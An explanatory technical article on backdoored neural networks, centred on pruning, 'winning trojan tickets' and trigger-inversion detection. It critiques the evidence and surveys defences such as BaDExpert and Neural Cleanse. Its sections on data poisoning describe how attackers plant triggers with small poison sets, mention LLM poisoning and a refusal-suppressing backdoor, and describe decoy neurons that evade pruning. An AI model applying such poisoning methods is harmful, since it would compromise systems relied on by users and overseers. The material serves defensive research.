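# Sparse trojan subnetworks and lottery-ticket analyses of backdoored neural networks

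## Backdoors, pruning and lottery tickets

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, a particular word or a style of writing. The network gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present, and otherwise does its ordinary job about as well as any other network. Pruning means deleting parts of a network, usually to reduce the compute needed to run it. Researchers have also pruned backdoored networks, both to remove the backdoors and to locate them in the weights.

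Some researchers have pruned a backdoored network to a tiny fraction of its weights and found that the backdoor still worked but the ordinary task no longer did. Others have removed a different part and disabled the backdoor while preserving the ordinary task. Both findings suggest that the trigger has its own parameters, perhaps ones the network did not otherwise use. But the pruning itself may have produced this separation, since a search through an enormous number of possible subnetworks can find one that behaves in a way no part of the intact network did.

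### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks its accuracy on held-out test images. Because the customer has fixed the architecture, a dishonest trainer can't add a second network to detect the trigger, and instead tampers with the training data so that the existing weights learn to detect it. In their street-sign experiment, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the network classify about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so the customer's check would have shown almost no sign of the backdoor.

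In a later experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Quarantine*, 2022) planted a backdoor in a network using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They put a 5 by 5 pixel patch in the upper right corner of 1% of the training images (500 pictures), changed the labels of those images to one target class, and then trained the network normally.

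The network learns the backdoor during training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over the whole training set. That set now includes, say, 500 patched pictures of frogs, ships and horses labelled "automobile". The patch is the one thing these pictures share, so the easiest way to fit them is to learn that the patch means "automobile". The network still learns the ordinary task from the other 49,500 pictures.

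Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly; on CIFAR-10, guessing scores 10%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images on which the network gives the attacker's answer. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ],

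where T adds the trigger to image x and y is the image's true class. The condition on the right leaves out pictures that belong to the target class anyway. Chen and colleagues define ASR over all test images, and on ten equal classes that definition gives even a perfect, untampered network an ASR of 10%. Small ASR figures from different papers are therefore not quite comparable.

An attacker can plant a backdoor with very little poisoned data. Turner and colleagues repeated the standard attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with about 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15% of the training set. For language models, a percentage may be the wrong measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of poisoned examples worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on up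 to 20 times more clean data.

Attacks that change the labels are called dirty-label attacks. Their obvious weakness is that a person who looks at the poisoned pictures will see a frog labelled as a car. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses the term clean-label for attacks that leave every label correct and alter only the images. Adding the patch to correctly labelled pictures does not work well on its own. When Turner and colleagues put it on a quarter of the target class, ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten possible targets. The network could already recognise those pictures from their content, so training did little to make it rely on the patch. They therefore first distorted the pictures slightly, making them hard for a network to classify but still recognisable to a person. With 75 such pictures, ASR passed 50% for half of the classes. *Clean-image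 Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks still tend to need more poisoned data and reach a lower ASR.

### Masks and sparsity

A network's weights can be written as a list, θ. A mask, m, is a list of the same length made up of ones, which keep the corresponding weights, and zeros, which delete them. The pruned network's weights are the entry-by-entry product m ⊙ θ. Choosing a subnetwork therefore means choosing a mask. ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in this literature, has about 274,000 weights and so 2^274,000 possible masks.

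Sparsity is the share of weights removed, but papers use the term inconsistently. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, use it for the share that remains, so a network that has lost three quarters of its weights has a sparsity of 25% in their notation and 75% in the ordinary sense. Chen and colleagues plot sparsity as the share removed, but describe a network that has lost 99.95% of its weights as having "0.05% sparsity".

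A mask can also remove units larger than single weights, such as a whole neuron with all its incoming and outgoing connections. In image networks the corresponding unit is the channel, the output of one filter that slides across the picture. In the transformers behind language models it is often the attention head, one of several components in each layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Chen and colleagues removed single weights, while *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which used pruning as a defence against backdoors, removed whole channels. If one neuron serves both the clean task and the backdoor, a mask over neurons has to keep or remove both, but a mask over weights may be able to remove one and keep the other.

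### Iterative magnitude pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

The commonest way to find a very sparse mask is iterative magnitude pruning. In Frankle and Carbin's version it goes as follows.

1. Give the network random starting weights, θ₀, and a mask made entirely of ones.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Rank the surviving weights by absolute size and set the mask to zero for the smallest, typically 20% of them.
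4. Put the remaining weights back to the values they had in θ₀.
5. Go back to step 2 with the thinner network, and repeat until it is sparse enough.

Pruning 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves 0.8ⁿ of the original weights after n rounds, which is 11% after ten rounds, about 1% after twenty, and one weight in 2,000 after thirty-four. Each round is a complete training run, so the procedure takes a lot of compute. Doing all the pruning in one round takes less, but Frankle and Carbin found that it does not find networks as small.

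Frankle and Carbin used the procedure to support the lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns ordinary networks without backdoors. The hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from those same weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. In symbols, there is a mask m with far fewer ones than θ has entries such that m ⊙ θ₀ trains to accuracy a′ ≥ a in j′ ≤ j steps, where a and j are the full network's accuracy and number of training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

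The clearest evidence in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" came from a network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. When 79% of the weights were pruned and the rest were reset to their original starting values, the network reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 96.4% pruned, it was still as accurate. As a control, the same remaining connections were given new random starting weights. These networks became less accurate than the full network at a sparsity of about 79%, compared with 97% for the "winning tickets", which kept their original starting values. The pattern of connections was therefore not enough without those values.

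The original recipe fails on larger networks. ResNet-50 is a much bigger classifier, usually trained on the large ImageNet collection. When its surviving weights were reset to their starting values, the pruned network was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full one and barely better than a network pruned at random (73.7% against 73.1%). In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) amended the hypothesis so that the weights return to their values at some early training step k instead of step 0, which is called rewinding. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), the same team found that k could be as early as step 500 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, less than 1% of the way through training, and about 5% of the way through for ResNet-50.

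To explain this, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from step k on the same data in different random orders, then blended the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If every blend was about as accurate as the copies, the outcome of training was more or less settled by step k. At high sparsity, pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they passed this test. Small networks passed from the start, while large ones needed a little training first. Because a network rewound to a later step no longer starts from random weights, they called it "matching" instead of a "winning" ticket.

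Research interest in lottery tickets has cooled. Finding tickets before training remains impractical, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), which quotes Frankle himself as no longer thinking that people should work on the subject. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) argues that so much retraining defeats the original purpose, which was to reduce the computation needed for training. The procedure is still used as a tool, and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) describes the same recipe of pruning 20% of the weights each round and rewinding to an early epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

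Chen and colleagues also used iterative magnitude pruning as a tool, training on poisoned data and rewinding to epoch 3 of 200 between rounds. After the last round, they kept the trained values of the surviving weights instead of rewinding them. They called the result a "winning trojan ticket", a very sparse subnetwork with a high attack success rate and chance-level clean accuracy. It is not a winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense of a subnetwork that could learn a task, because it already performs the backdoor without further training.

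The procedure also makes no use of the trigger, since it ranks weights by magnitude alone. Magnitude is a reasonable guide late in training because, in the toy models of *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026), dense training has by then encoded much of the useful structure in the magnitude ranking. If the training data contained a backdoor, much of the backdoor's structure is presumably encoded there too.

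### Four claims about where a backdoor lives

"The backdoor lives in its own parameters" can mean at least four things. For a set of parameters S:

- S is sufficient if it runs the backdoor alone. Delete everything else and ASR stays high.
- S is necessary if the backdoor fails without it. Delete S and ASR collapses.
- S is separate if the clean task does not use it. Delete S and clean accuracy stays where it was.
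- S is spare if the clean task would have left it idle anyway, had the training data been clean.

A very small network is enough to show how these differ. Suppose it sorts photographs into cats and dogs, half of each, and the attacker wants the answer "dog". Input d is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. Input t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The network has two hidden neurons. A adds d and t, and B copies t. The output adds A and B, and the answer is "dog" if the sum exceeds 0.5. All five weights equal 1. On clean pictures the sum is d, so every answer is right. On a cat with the trigger the sum is 2, so the answer is "dog". Clean accuracy and ASR are both 100%.

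| Set S | ASR with S alone | ASR without S | Clean accuracy without S | Claims that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron B | 100% | 100% | 100% | sufficient, separate |
| Neuron A | 100% | 100% | 50% | sufficient |
| Neurons A and B | 100% | 0% | 50% | sufficient, necessary |
| The two weights leading from t | 0% | 0% | 100% | necessary, separate |

Neuron B alone is a small winning trojan ticket, with full ASR and clean accuracy at chance. Finding it does not show that the backdoor is confined to B, because the trigger works just as well through A after B is deleted. Deleting the two weights leading from t instead leaves a network that does the clean task perfectly and does not respond to the trigger. So a single network yields both of the opposite results in the literature, even though neuron A processes both dogs and triggers.

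A set of weights can pass several tests at once and still miss part of the path that the trigger's signal takes. Adding B's output weight to the set in the last row gives a set that is sufficient, necessary and separate, but in the intact network half of the trigger's signal still reaches the output through A's output weight, which the clean task needs.

Real networks have this kind of redundancy. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes "backup" attention heads in language models, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The paper also uses a similar pair of toy circuits, an AND and an OR, to show that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), interpretability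 researchers often conclude from evidence of sufficiency alone that they have found the mechanism.

Whether a backdoor uses separate neurons seems to depend on how the network was trained. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit classifier that appeared to respond only to the trigger. Their street-sign network had no such filters, but its last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues then showed that an attacker can prevent this separation. They pruned the idle neurons from a clean network, trained the remaining neurons on poisoned data, and restored the idle ones as decoys. In the resulting face-recognition network, clean and triggered pictures activated the same neurons, and the attack worked as well as before (ASR 99.8%, clean accuracy 97.4%).

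"Spare" is the hardest of the four claims to test, because it concerns a training run that never took place. In the cats-and-dogs example, suppose one dog in fifty faces away from the camera. Clean training would have turned neuron B into a detector for those dogs. Poisoned training made it a trigger detector instead, so the network now gets those dogs wrong, which lowers its clean accuracy by one percentage point. Deleting B from the finished network changes nothing on clean pictures, so B is separate, but it was not spare, because clean training would have used it. Finding that out would require training a second network from the same starting weights on clean data and seeing what B did there.

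Liu and colleagues argue that a successful backdoor implies "spare learning capacity" in the network. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves a version of this claim. It defines memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a class of functions can memorise on top of the correct classifier, and proves that a backdoor attack is possible if and only if that number is above zero. But this capacity is a property of the whole class of functions, such as everything a given architecture can compute under any setting of its weights, and has no location inside a trained network. A network can have room for a backdoor without having any idle weights, because training can adjust all of the weights to fit both tasks.

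## A tiny subnetwork that keeps the backdoor and loses the task

Chen and colleagues pruned their backdoored CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 until about one weight in 2,000 was left. The remaining subnetwork had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.49% but a clean accuracy of only 11.38%, barely above chance.

The team retrained the network after every round of pruning, so the final weights are not simply a subset of the original network's weights. A network that gave the target class for every picture, with or without a trigger, would score almost the same on both measures. The results therefore don't establish that pruning removed the clean task and left the backdoor's own weights behind.

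### From 270,000 weights to about 140

Chen and colleagues used iterative magnitude pruning, training on the poisoned data in every round. They rewound the weights to epoch 3 of 200 between rounds and kept the trained weights after the last one. Pruning 20% of the remaining weights in each of 34 rounds leaves about 140 of ResNet-20's weights, an average of seven per layer. Almost all of the full network's weights are in 3 by 3 kernels. The layout in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced this type of network, has 29,744 of these kernels, so more than 99.5% of them must have no weights left.

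| Rounds of pruning | Weights removed | Weights left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.3% | about 29,000 | Clean accuracy and ASR both hold up |
| 21 | 99.1% | about 2,500 | Start of the range where the two part |
| 34 | 99.95% | about 140 | Clean accuracy 11.38%, ASR 94.49% |

Between the first row and the last, according to Chen and colleagues, clean accuracy at first falls much faster than ASR and stays below it. With further pruning, both drop to a fairly low level. Then, at one sparsity, ASR "surges" while clean accuracy stays low. The winning trojan ticket is the subnetwork at that peak in ASR.

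Here the backdoor mostly failed, then came back when the network had even fewer weights. If the backdoor had its own weights and pruning were removing the others first, ASR should have stayed high until pruning reached the backdoor's weights, then fallen permanently. Retraining makes the recovery possible because the surviving weights can learn the trigger again in each round.

The earlier part of the curve, where ASR merely outlasts clean accuracy, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because high ASR is easier to maintain. For high clean accuracy, the network must sort images correctly into ten classes, while for high ASR it only has to output the target class. Any damage that biases the network towards that class will raise ASR and lower clean accuracy, regardless of what happens to the trigger's weights.

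### What 34 rounds of retraining change

Rewinding discards the trained weight values at the end of every round, so only the mask carries over to the next. The ticket's final values therefore come from a single later training run, not from the original backdoored network. That run started from the epoch-3 values and continued on the poisoned data for 197 more epochs, with all but about 140 weights fixed at zero.

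The experiment is therefore evidence that about 140 well-chosen weights can learn a backdoor, but it doesn't show that the same weights were sufficient for the backdoor in the full network. Testing that would require applying the final mask to the original trained weights and measuring ASR before any retraining, which the recipe doesn't include.

The rewinding point may matter too. By epoch 3 the network has trained on every patched picture three times. *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors as shortcuts that networks learn early in training, much faster than ordinary features. If so, the epoch-3 values may already contain much of the backdoor but little of the clean task, which would favor the backdoor in every round. Rewinding to the random starting weights instead would test this.

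The ticket is also fragile. Ten further training steps weaken the effect, and Chen and colleagues use this change to find the ticket without knowing the trigger. They report that tickets usually sit in sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. The high ASR therefore depends on precise values for the 140 weights, and the mask alone does not guarantee it.

### Which masks produce a ticket

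Chen and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the mask. One-shot magnitude pruning, which deletes all the unwanted weights in a single step, produced winning trojan tickets. SNIP, which scores each weight by how much its removal would affect the loss, also produced them, but random pruning did not. When they varied the share of weights removed in each round of the iterative procedure, they found tickets at 10% and 20% but not at 40%.

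The SNIP result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pruning locates the backdoor. Standard SNIP chooses the mask before training, when the network has no backdoor to locate. If the experiment used it that way, the surviving weights must have learned the trigger afterwards, and the mask would have selected weights well suited to learning a backdoor.

They suggest that pruning 40% of the weights at a time fails because such aggressive pruning destroys the information about the trojan. This fits poorly with their one-shot result, since deleting 99.95% of the weights at once is far more aggressive. A more mundane explanation is that the peak is narrow and larger steps skip over it. Between 99% and 99.95% sparsity, pruning 20% at a time gives 14 networks to examine, while pruning 40% gives six.

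Random pruning is a weak control at this sparsity. ResNet-20's first layer has 432 weights, and a random mask that keeps 0.05% of them leaves 0.2 on average. If the mask treats all layers alike, about four networks in five will have no first-layer weights, so no information about the image can reach the output. Such a network can't detect a trigger however long it trains. The comparison shows that the choice of weights matters, but perhaps only because a sensible mask keeps the input connected to the output.

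### Does the ticket respond to the trigger at all?

Suppose pruning damages a ten-class network so badly that it outputs the target class for every picture. Its clean accuracy is 10%, because a tenth of the pictures belong to that class, and its ASR is 100%. By the usual two measures it is a perfect winning trojan ticket, even though the trigger has no effect on its output.

The ticket gave some other answer for 5.51% of triggered pictures, so it is not quite that network, but a slightly less extreme version fits the numbers. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, 1,000 per class. A network could give the target class for 9,449 of them and give the same answers with or without the patch. Its ASR, counted over all test pictures as Chen and colleagues count it, would be 94.49%. Its clean accuracy could be anything from 4.5% to 15.5%, depending on which 551 pictures get other answers and how many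 of those answers are right.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR | Clean pictures classified as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the target class | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Gives the target class for 94.49% of pictures, patch or no patch | 4.5% to 15.5% | 94.49% | 94.49% |
| Detects the trigger and otherwise guesses | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Detects the trigger and otherwise always gives one wrong class | 10% | 100% | 0% |
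| Winning trojan ticket | 11.38% | 94.49% | not reported |

The last column would separate these cases, and Chen and colleagues give no figure for it. Leaving pictures of the target class out of the ASR, as some other papers do, would not help, because a constant answer still scores 100%. The useful quantity is the difference that the trigger makes:

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ] − Pr[ f(x) = target | y ≠ target ].

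The difference between the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered inputs and on clean ones is zero for any network that ignores the trigger and close to one for a working backdoor. *SafeSeek* (2026), a later paper on language models, reports both rates for its backdoor circuits, with an ASR of 100% on triggered prompts and about 0% on clean ones.

The arithmetic allows the constant-answer explanation, and there are other reasons to take it seriously. Poisoning makes the target class the most common label in the training set. If the 500 patched pictures come evenly from all ten classes, the target ends up with 5,450 pictures and every other class with 4,950. A network that gets no information from the picture minimizes its training loss by predicting labels in proportion to their frequency, so its top answer is always the target.

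Such a network would not need many weights to favour one class. Pruning usually leaves in place the batch-normalisation parameters, which scale and shift each channel's output. ResNet-20 has about 1,400 of these, ten times the number of weights left in the ticket. If the team followed this practice, training could still adjust all of them.

The peak could also be partly luck. Suppose each of the 14 networks between 99% and 99.95% sparsity predicted a single class for every input, chosen at random from the ten. The chance that at least one of them predicted the target class would be 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. A plot of ASR against sparsity would then be low almost everywhere, with a sudden spike.

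The training objective raises another doubt. A network that predicts only the label frequencies has an average loss of about 2.3. Learning the trigger perfectly would lower that by roughly 0.02, because triggered pictures are only 1% of the data. A crude cue, such as that very blue pictures tend to be ships or aeroplanes, helps with the other 99%. It would be a little surprising if training turned the last 140 weights into a good trigger detector that had learned almost nothing from colour.

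A trigger detector could still fit into 140 weights. A filter in the first layer has only 27, nine for each colour. ResNet-20 has shortcuts that can carry the filter's output past later layers without using any weights, and a single weight in the final layer could use that output to raise the target class's score. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same kind of arrangement on a larger scale. It replaces less than 0.05% of VGG-16, a much larger image classifier, with a small subnetwork trained separately to activate on the trigger and stay inactive on ordinary pictures. A very small subnetwork therefore doesn't have to give the same answer for every input, although 0.05% of VGG-16 is much more than 140 weights.

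Some other results from Chen and colleagues also count against the constant-answer explanation. Most random masks should produce networks that get nothing from the picture. If label frequencies were enough to make such networks answer with the target class, random pruning would have produced plenty of apparent tickets, but it produced none. Chen and colleagues also found tickets with a clean-label attack, where the altered pictures keep their correct labels and the target class is no larger than the others. Although their method failed to locate the ticket accurately in three of ten runs, and a 70% success rate is no better than the 77% that luck might give, label imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

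The best evidence comes from trigger inversion, which searches for the smallest change to a picture that pushes a network towards a given class. If the ticket already gave the target class for nearly every picture, the search would need almost no change. With 100 clean pictures, it found a change equivalent to about 40 fully altered pixels. With ten, it found one equivalent to 28, close to the 25 pixels of the real patch. The search stops early to save time, so it may not have reached the true minimum, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a network that always gives the target class.

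A control experiment supports the same conclusion. When the team applied their procedure to a network trained on clean data and ran the same search for all ten classes, every class required a change of at least 240. So in this case, extreme pruning did not leave a network with one default answer.

The ticket probably does respond to the trigger, but how selectively is less clear. It might predict the target class for 10% of clean pictures or for 60%, and the second would make it a poor backdoor. This would be easy to check, because Chen and colleagues released their code with a pretrained CIFAR-10 model. Someone would only have to run a ticket on the 10,000 clean test pictures and count how many it assigns to the target class.

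### The same split without pruning

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) separated the backdoor from the clean task without deleting any weights. In *BaDExpert*, they briefly fine-tuned a backdoored network at a low learning rate on a small set of clean images, with each label shifted to the next class. The network lost most of its clean accuracy but kept a high ASR. This held across many attacks and several architectures, including a vision transformer.

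This version of the experiment avoids both problems with the ticket. The network starts from its delivered weights and never trains on a triggered picture, so the backdoor must have been there already. And because the wrong labels cover all ten classes, a network that always gave the target class would not fit them. Xie and colleagues then used the altered network to catch triggered inputs. Their simple rule rejects any input for which the altered network still gives the same class as the original. If the altered network always gave the target class, this rule would reject every clean picture of that class. In practice they added another network, fine-tuned on correct labels, and against one attack the combination caught over 97% of triggered pictures while rejecting fewer than 1% of clean ones.

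But the method gives no information about where the backdoor is, because every weight is still in place and training may have adjusted all of them. A network can lose one behaviour and keep another even when the same weights produce both.

Li and colleagues treat pruning as one of several ways to obtain what they call a backdoor-exposed model. Their main method, clean unlearning, increases the network's error on a few clean examples. They also use fine-tuning and small perturbations of the weights. They tested the general approach on ten attacks on image classifiers and six on text classifiers. Because the backdoor can survive such different kinds of damage, its survival probably depends more on what it has to compute than on where it is in the network. It only has to link one conspicuous pattern to one answer, while the clean task depends on many features that can go wrong.

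A backdoor can survive pruning while sharing neurons with the clean task. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) planted clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. It then pruned the neurons that fired least on clean inputs until clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. ASR did not change in three of the settings, and the largest average drop in the others was 28 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with neurons that were already active on clean inputs, which left no inactive backdoor neurons to remove.

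Not all researchers agree that magnitude pruning favours backdoors. *RIBAC* (2022) argues that a small weight may still matter to the attack, so pruning by magnitude alone is likely to leave a weak backdoor. Its attacker therefore takes the backdoor into account when choosing the pruning mask. The disagreement with Chen and colleagues may be smaller than it seems, because they retrain on poisoned data after each round of pruning, which can repair the damage.

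*Trap and Replace* (2022) tries to create the separation during training. It adds a second objective, reconstructing the input picture, which keeps most of the network largely free of the backdoor and confines it to a small subnetwork that the defender can replace. The method requires the poisoned training set, and it suggests that ordinary training does not reliably confine the backdoor to such a subnetwork. The evidence in language models is also mixed. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that removing whole components damaged a refusal-suppressing backdoor faster than general ability, but this did not hold for a backdoor that steered sentiment.

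## Using pruning to detect a backdoor and reconstruct its trigger

Chen and colleagues used pruning to detect backdoored networks. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't measure ASR, and so can't use it to find a pruned network that has kept the backdoor. Chen and colleagues instead identified the winning trojan ticket with a score that doesn't depend on the trigger, then used that ticket to reconstruct the trigger. The triggers they recovered this way worked much better than those they recovered from the full network.

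The method takes a lot of computation, though, and the defender must have the poisoned training data. Other detectors need only the weights, or a few quickly pruned copies of the network. Some are very accurate, but they do not locate the backdoor or reconstruct the trigger.

### A score for finding the ticket

The score comes from linear mode connectivity, the blending test that Frankle and colleagues used to study when training settles on an outcome. Take two networks with the same architecture and weights φ₁ and φ₂, and let E be the share of pictures a network gets wrong. Each value of α between 0 and 1 gives a blend of the two, αφ₁ + (1 − α)φ₂. The error barrier is the highest error on the line between them, minus the mean error of the two ends:

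max over α of E(αφ₁ + (1 − α)φ₂) − ½[E(φ₁) + E(φ₂)].

Frankle and colleagues blended each pair of networks at 30 evenly spaced values of α and counted the pair as linearly connected if the barrier was below two percentage points. When two copies of ResNet-20 shared only their random starting weights, the barrier was far above this threshold, and the worst blends did no better than guessing. Copies that also shared the first 3% of training were linearly connected.

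Chen and colleagues apply the formula to a pruned network and a copy of it that they have trained for ten more steps. If the pruned network is m ⊙ θ and the copy is m ⊙ θ′, the trojan score is

S = max over α of E(m ⊙ [αθ + (1 − α)θ′]) − ½[E(m ⊙ θ) + E(m ⊙ θ′)].

Suppose, for illustration, that the pruned network gets 88% of pictures wrong, its copy 82%, and the worst blend of the two 90%. The score is the worst blend's error minus the mean error of the network and its copy, which is 90 − 85 = 5 points. If a less heavily pruned network has an error of 40%, its copy 38%, and the worst blend 40%, the score is 40 − 39 = 1 point. Chen and colleagues compute the score at each sparsity and take the network with the highest score as the ticket.

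Ten steps with batches of 128 images, a common setting for ResNet-20, cover less than 3% of one pass through the training data. An ordinary trained network would hardly change in so few steps, so its score should be close to zero. The ticket usually sits in a sharp minimum, so Chen and colleagues expect even ten steps to disturb it.

The invented example also shows a weakness in the score. Only 2 of the 5 points come from a hump in the middle of the line. The other 3 arise because the copy has a lower error than the original. The line includes its ends, so the score can never be less than half the difference between their errors. *Model Merging* (2026), a text on combining networks, describes a barrier of zero as a line along which the loss never rises above the average of its ends, which is possible only if the ends are equally good. Frankle and colleagues compared two complete training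 runs, which usually finish with similar errors, so the weakness made little difference to their results. But Chen and colleagues compare a network with a slightly later version of itself, so a high score could mean that the network is in a sharp minimum or just that it was still improving.

The ticket's error on clean pictures is already 88.62%, and a network that always gives the same answer has an error of 90%. A hump on clean pictures can therefore add only about 1.4 points, unless some blend does worse than guessing.

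Instability is not unique to backdoored networks, since Frankle and colleagues also found it in sparse networks trained on clean data. A clean network pruned to 99.95% might produce a peak too, and in any case one of the pruned networks must have the highest score. The defender can use the peak to decide where to look for a trigger, but needs other evidence to establish whether one exists.

### Searching the ticket for the trigger

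That job falls to trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, made popular. For a suspected target class t, the search adjusts a pattern of colours, δ, and a mask over the picture, z, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. (This mask is separate from the one that prunes the weights.) Where z is 1, the pattern replaces the picture completely, and where z is 0 the picture stays as it was:

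x′ = (1 − z) ⊙ x + z ⊙ δ.

Gradient descent then looks for the z and δ that minimise

average over x of loss(f(x′), t) + γ‖z‖₁,

with the network's weights held fixed. The first term is small when the network answers t for the altered pictures. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it penalises large changes, and γ sets the balance between the two.

The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so they repeat the search for every class and suspect the one with the smallest mask. Making the network classify any picture as a ship normally requires altering much of the picture, but a small patch is enough if "ship" is the attacker's target. One class will always have the smallest mask, even in a clean network, so the mask's size matters as well as its rank. In Chen and colleagues' clean control network, every class needed a much larger mask than the ticket's target class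 did.

Running a separate search for each class takes ten searches on the CIFAR-10 dataset and a hundred on CIFAR-100. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method called K-Arm, which switches between classes and favours those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods. The report is the final one from TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019 as a programme to find backdoors in trained networks.

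Chen and colleagues ran the search on both the ticket and the full, or dense, network, and measured the ASR of the recovered triggers.

| Attack | Trigger recovered from the ticket | Trigger recovered from the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured (RGB) patch | 99.6% | 48.0% |
| Clean-label attack | 99.8% | 9.6% |

For the clean-label attack, searching the full network was useless, because a trigger with no effect would have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 10% under Chen and colleagues' definition.

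These low figures are a little odd, because the search keeps adjusting the trigger until the network gives the target class, so the trigger should work at least on the network it came from. The scoring probably explains this. Before measuring ASR, Chen and colleagues cut the recovered mask down to the size of the true trigger. If the search on the full network spread its change thinly over the whole image, the cut would remove most of it, whereas a compact patch would survive. The table may therefore show mainly that the ticket yields more compact triggers. That is still useful, but a real defender would not know how much to cut.

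Chen and colleagues also do not say which network they scored the recovered triggers on. A score on the ticket would be weak evidence about the network the defender wants to check, because the ticket's weights come from a later training run. A score on the full network would be much better evidence, since a trigger recovered from about 140 weights would then work on all 270,000. They may have used the full network, because the real patch had an ASR of only 94.49% on the ticket in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier. But the search could have found a trigger that worked better on the ticket than the real patch did.

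Extreme pruning may make a ticket easier to search than the full network by destroying most of the shortcuts that could be mistaken for an attacker's trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". A clean network learns them from its data, for example by associating cows with grass, and they too can push a picture into a class. Ex-Ray, another method from the programme, screens them out by comparing a recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes and discarding it if they largely coincide.

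If that is the reason, the search would work wherever the backdoor was in the original network, as long as the retrained ticket had learned the trigger and little else.

Chen and colleagues also recovered triggers using images of random noise instead of real images. This makes sense for a network that responds to the patch and ignores most of the rest of the image. The practical advantage is limited, because anyone who has produced a ticket by their method already has 50,000 training images.

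### What the defender needs, and when the method fails

The defender needs the training set, including the poisoned images, because each round of pruning retrains the network on it. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, retraining took 34 rounds of 197 epochs, about 6,700 in total, compared with 200 to train the original network.

A customer who receives a finished network from a dishonest trainer, as in *BadNets*, cannot meet these requirements. They suit a company that collected its own data, perhaps from the internet, and worries that someone tampered with it. The fine-tuning method of Xie and colleagues requires much less, but it does not reconstruct the trigger.

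Besides failing in three of ten runs with clean-label attacks, the method failed in two of ten on unpoisoned data, where a failure presumably means a false alarm. Ten runs are too few to estimate either rate precisely, since two failures in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A false-alarm rate near 20% would be a serious problem when checking many networks. If one in a hundred had a backdoor, the method would flag about 20 clean networks for every backdoored one it caught.

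WaNet is a harder test than a patch because its trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture. The standard attack also trains the network on randomly warped pictures with correct labels, so that it learns to respond only to one particular warp. Chen and colleagues left these pictures out of their experiment, so their result applies to a weaker attack than standard WaNet.

Some of these difficulties apply to trigger inversion in general. Reese and colleagues note that it assumes a small, consistent trigger and can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class. They still consider it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew. The search is even harder in language models because text can't be adjusted smoothly the way pixels can.

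### Detecting a backdoor without locating it

Pruning can also reveal a backdoor without any ticket. Bajcsy and Majurski (2021), in *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*, rank the filters in each layer by the size of their weights. They then make several copies of the network, often five or fifteen, and prune a different part of the ranking in each. They measure each copy's accuracy on a few clean pictures, sometimes only ten, and a linear formula turns the accuracies A₁ to Aₙ into a prediction:

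b₀ + b₁A₁ + … + bₙAₙ.

They fit the coefficients b to networks already known to be clean or backdoored. The check takes less than a minute per network on an ordinary processor.

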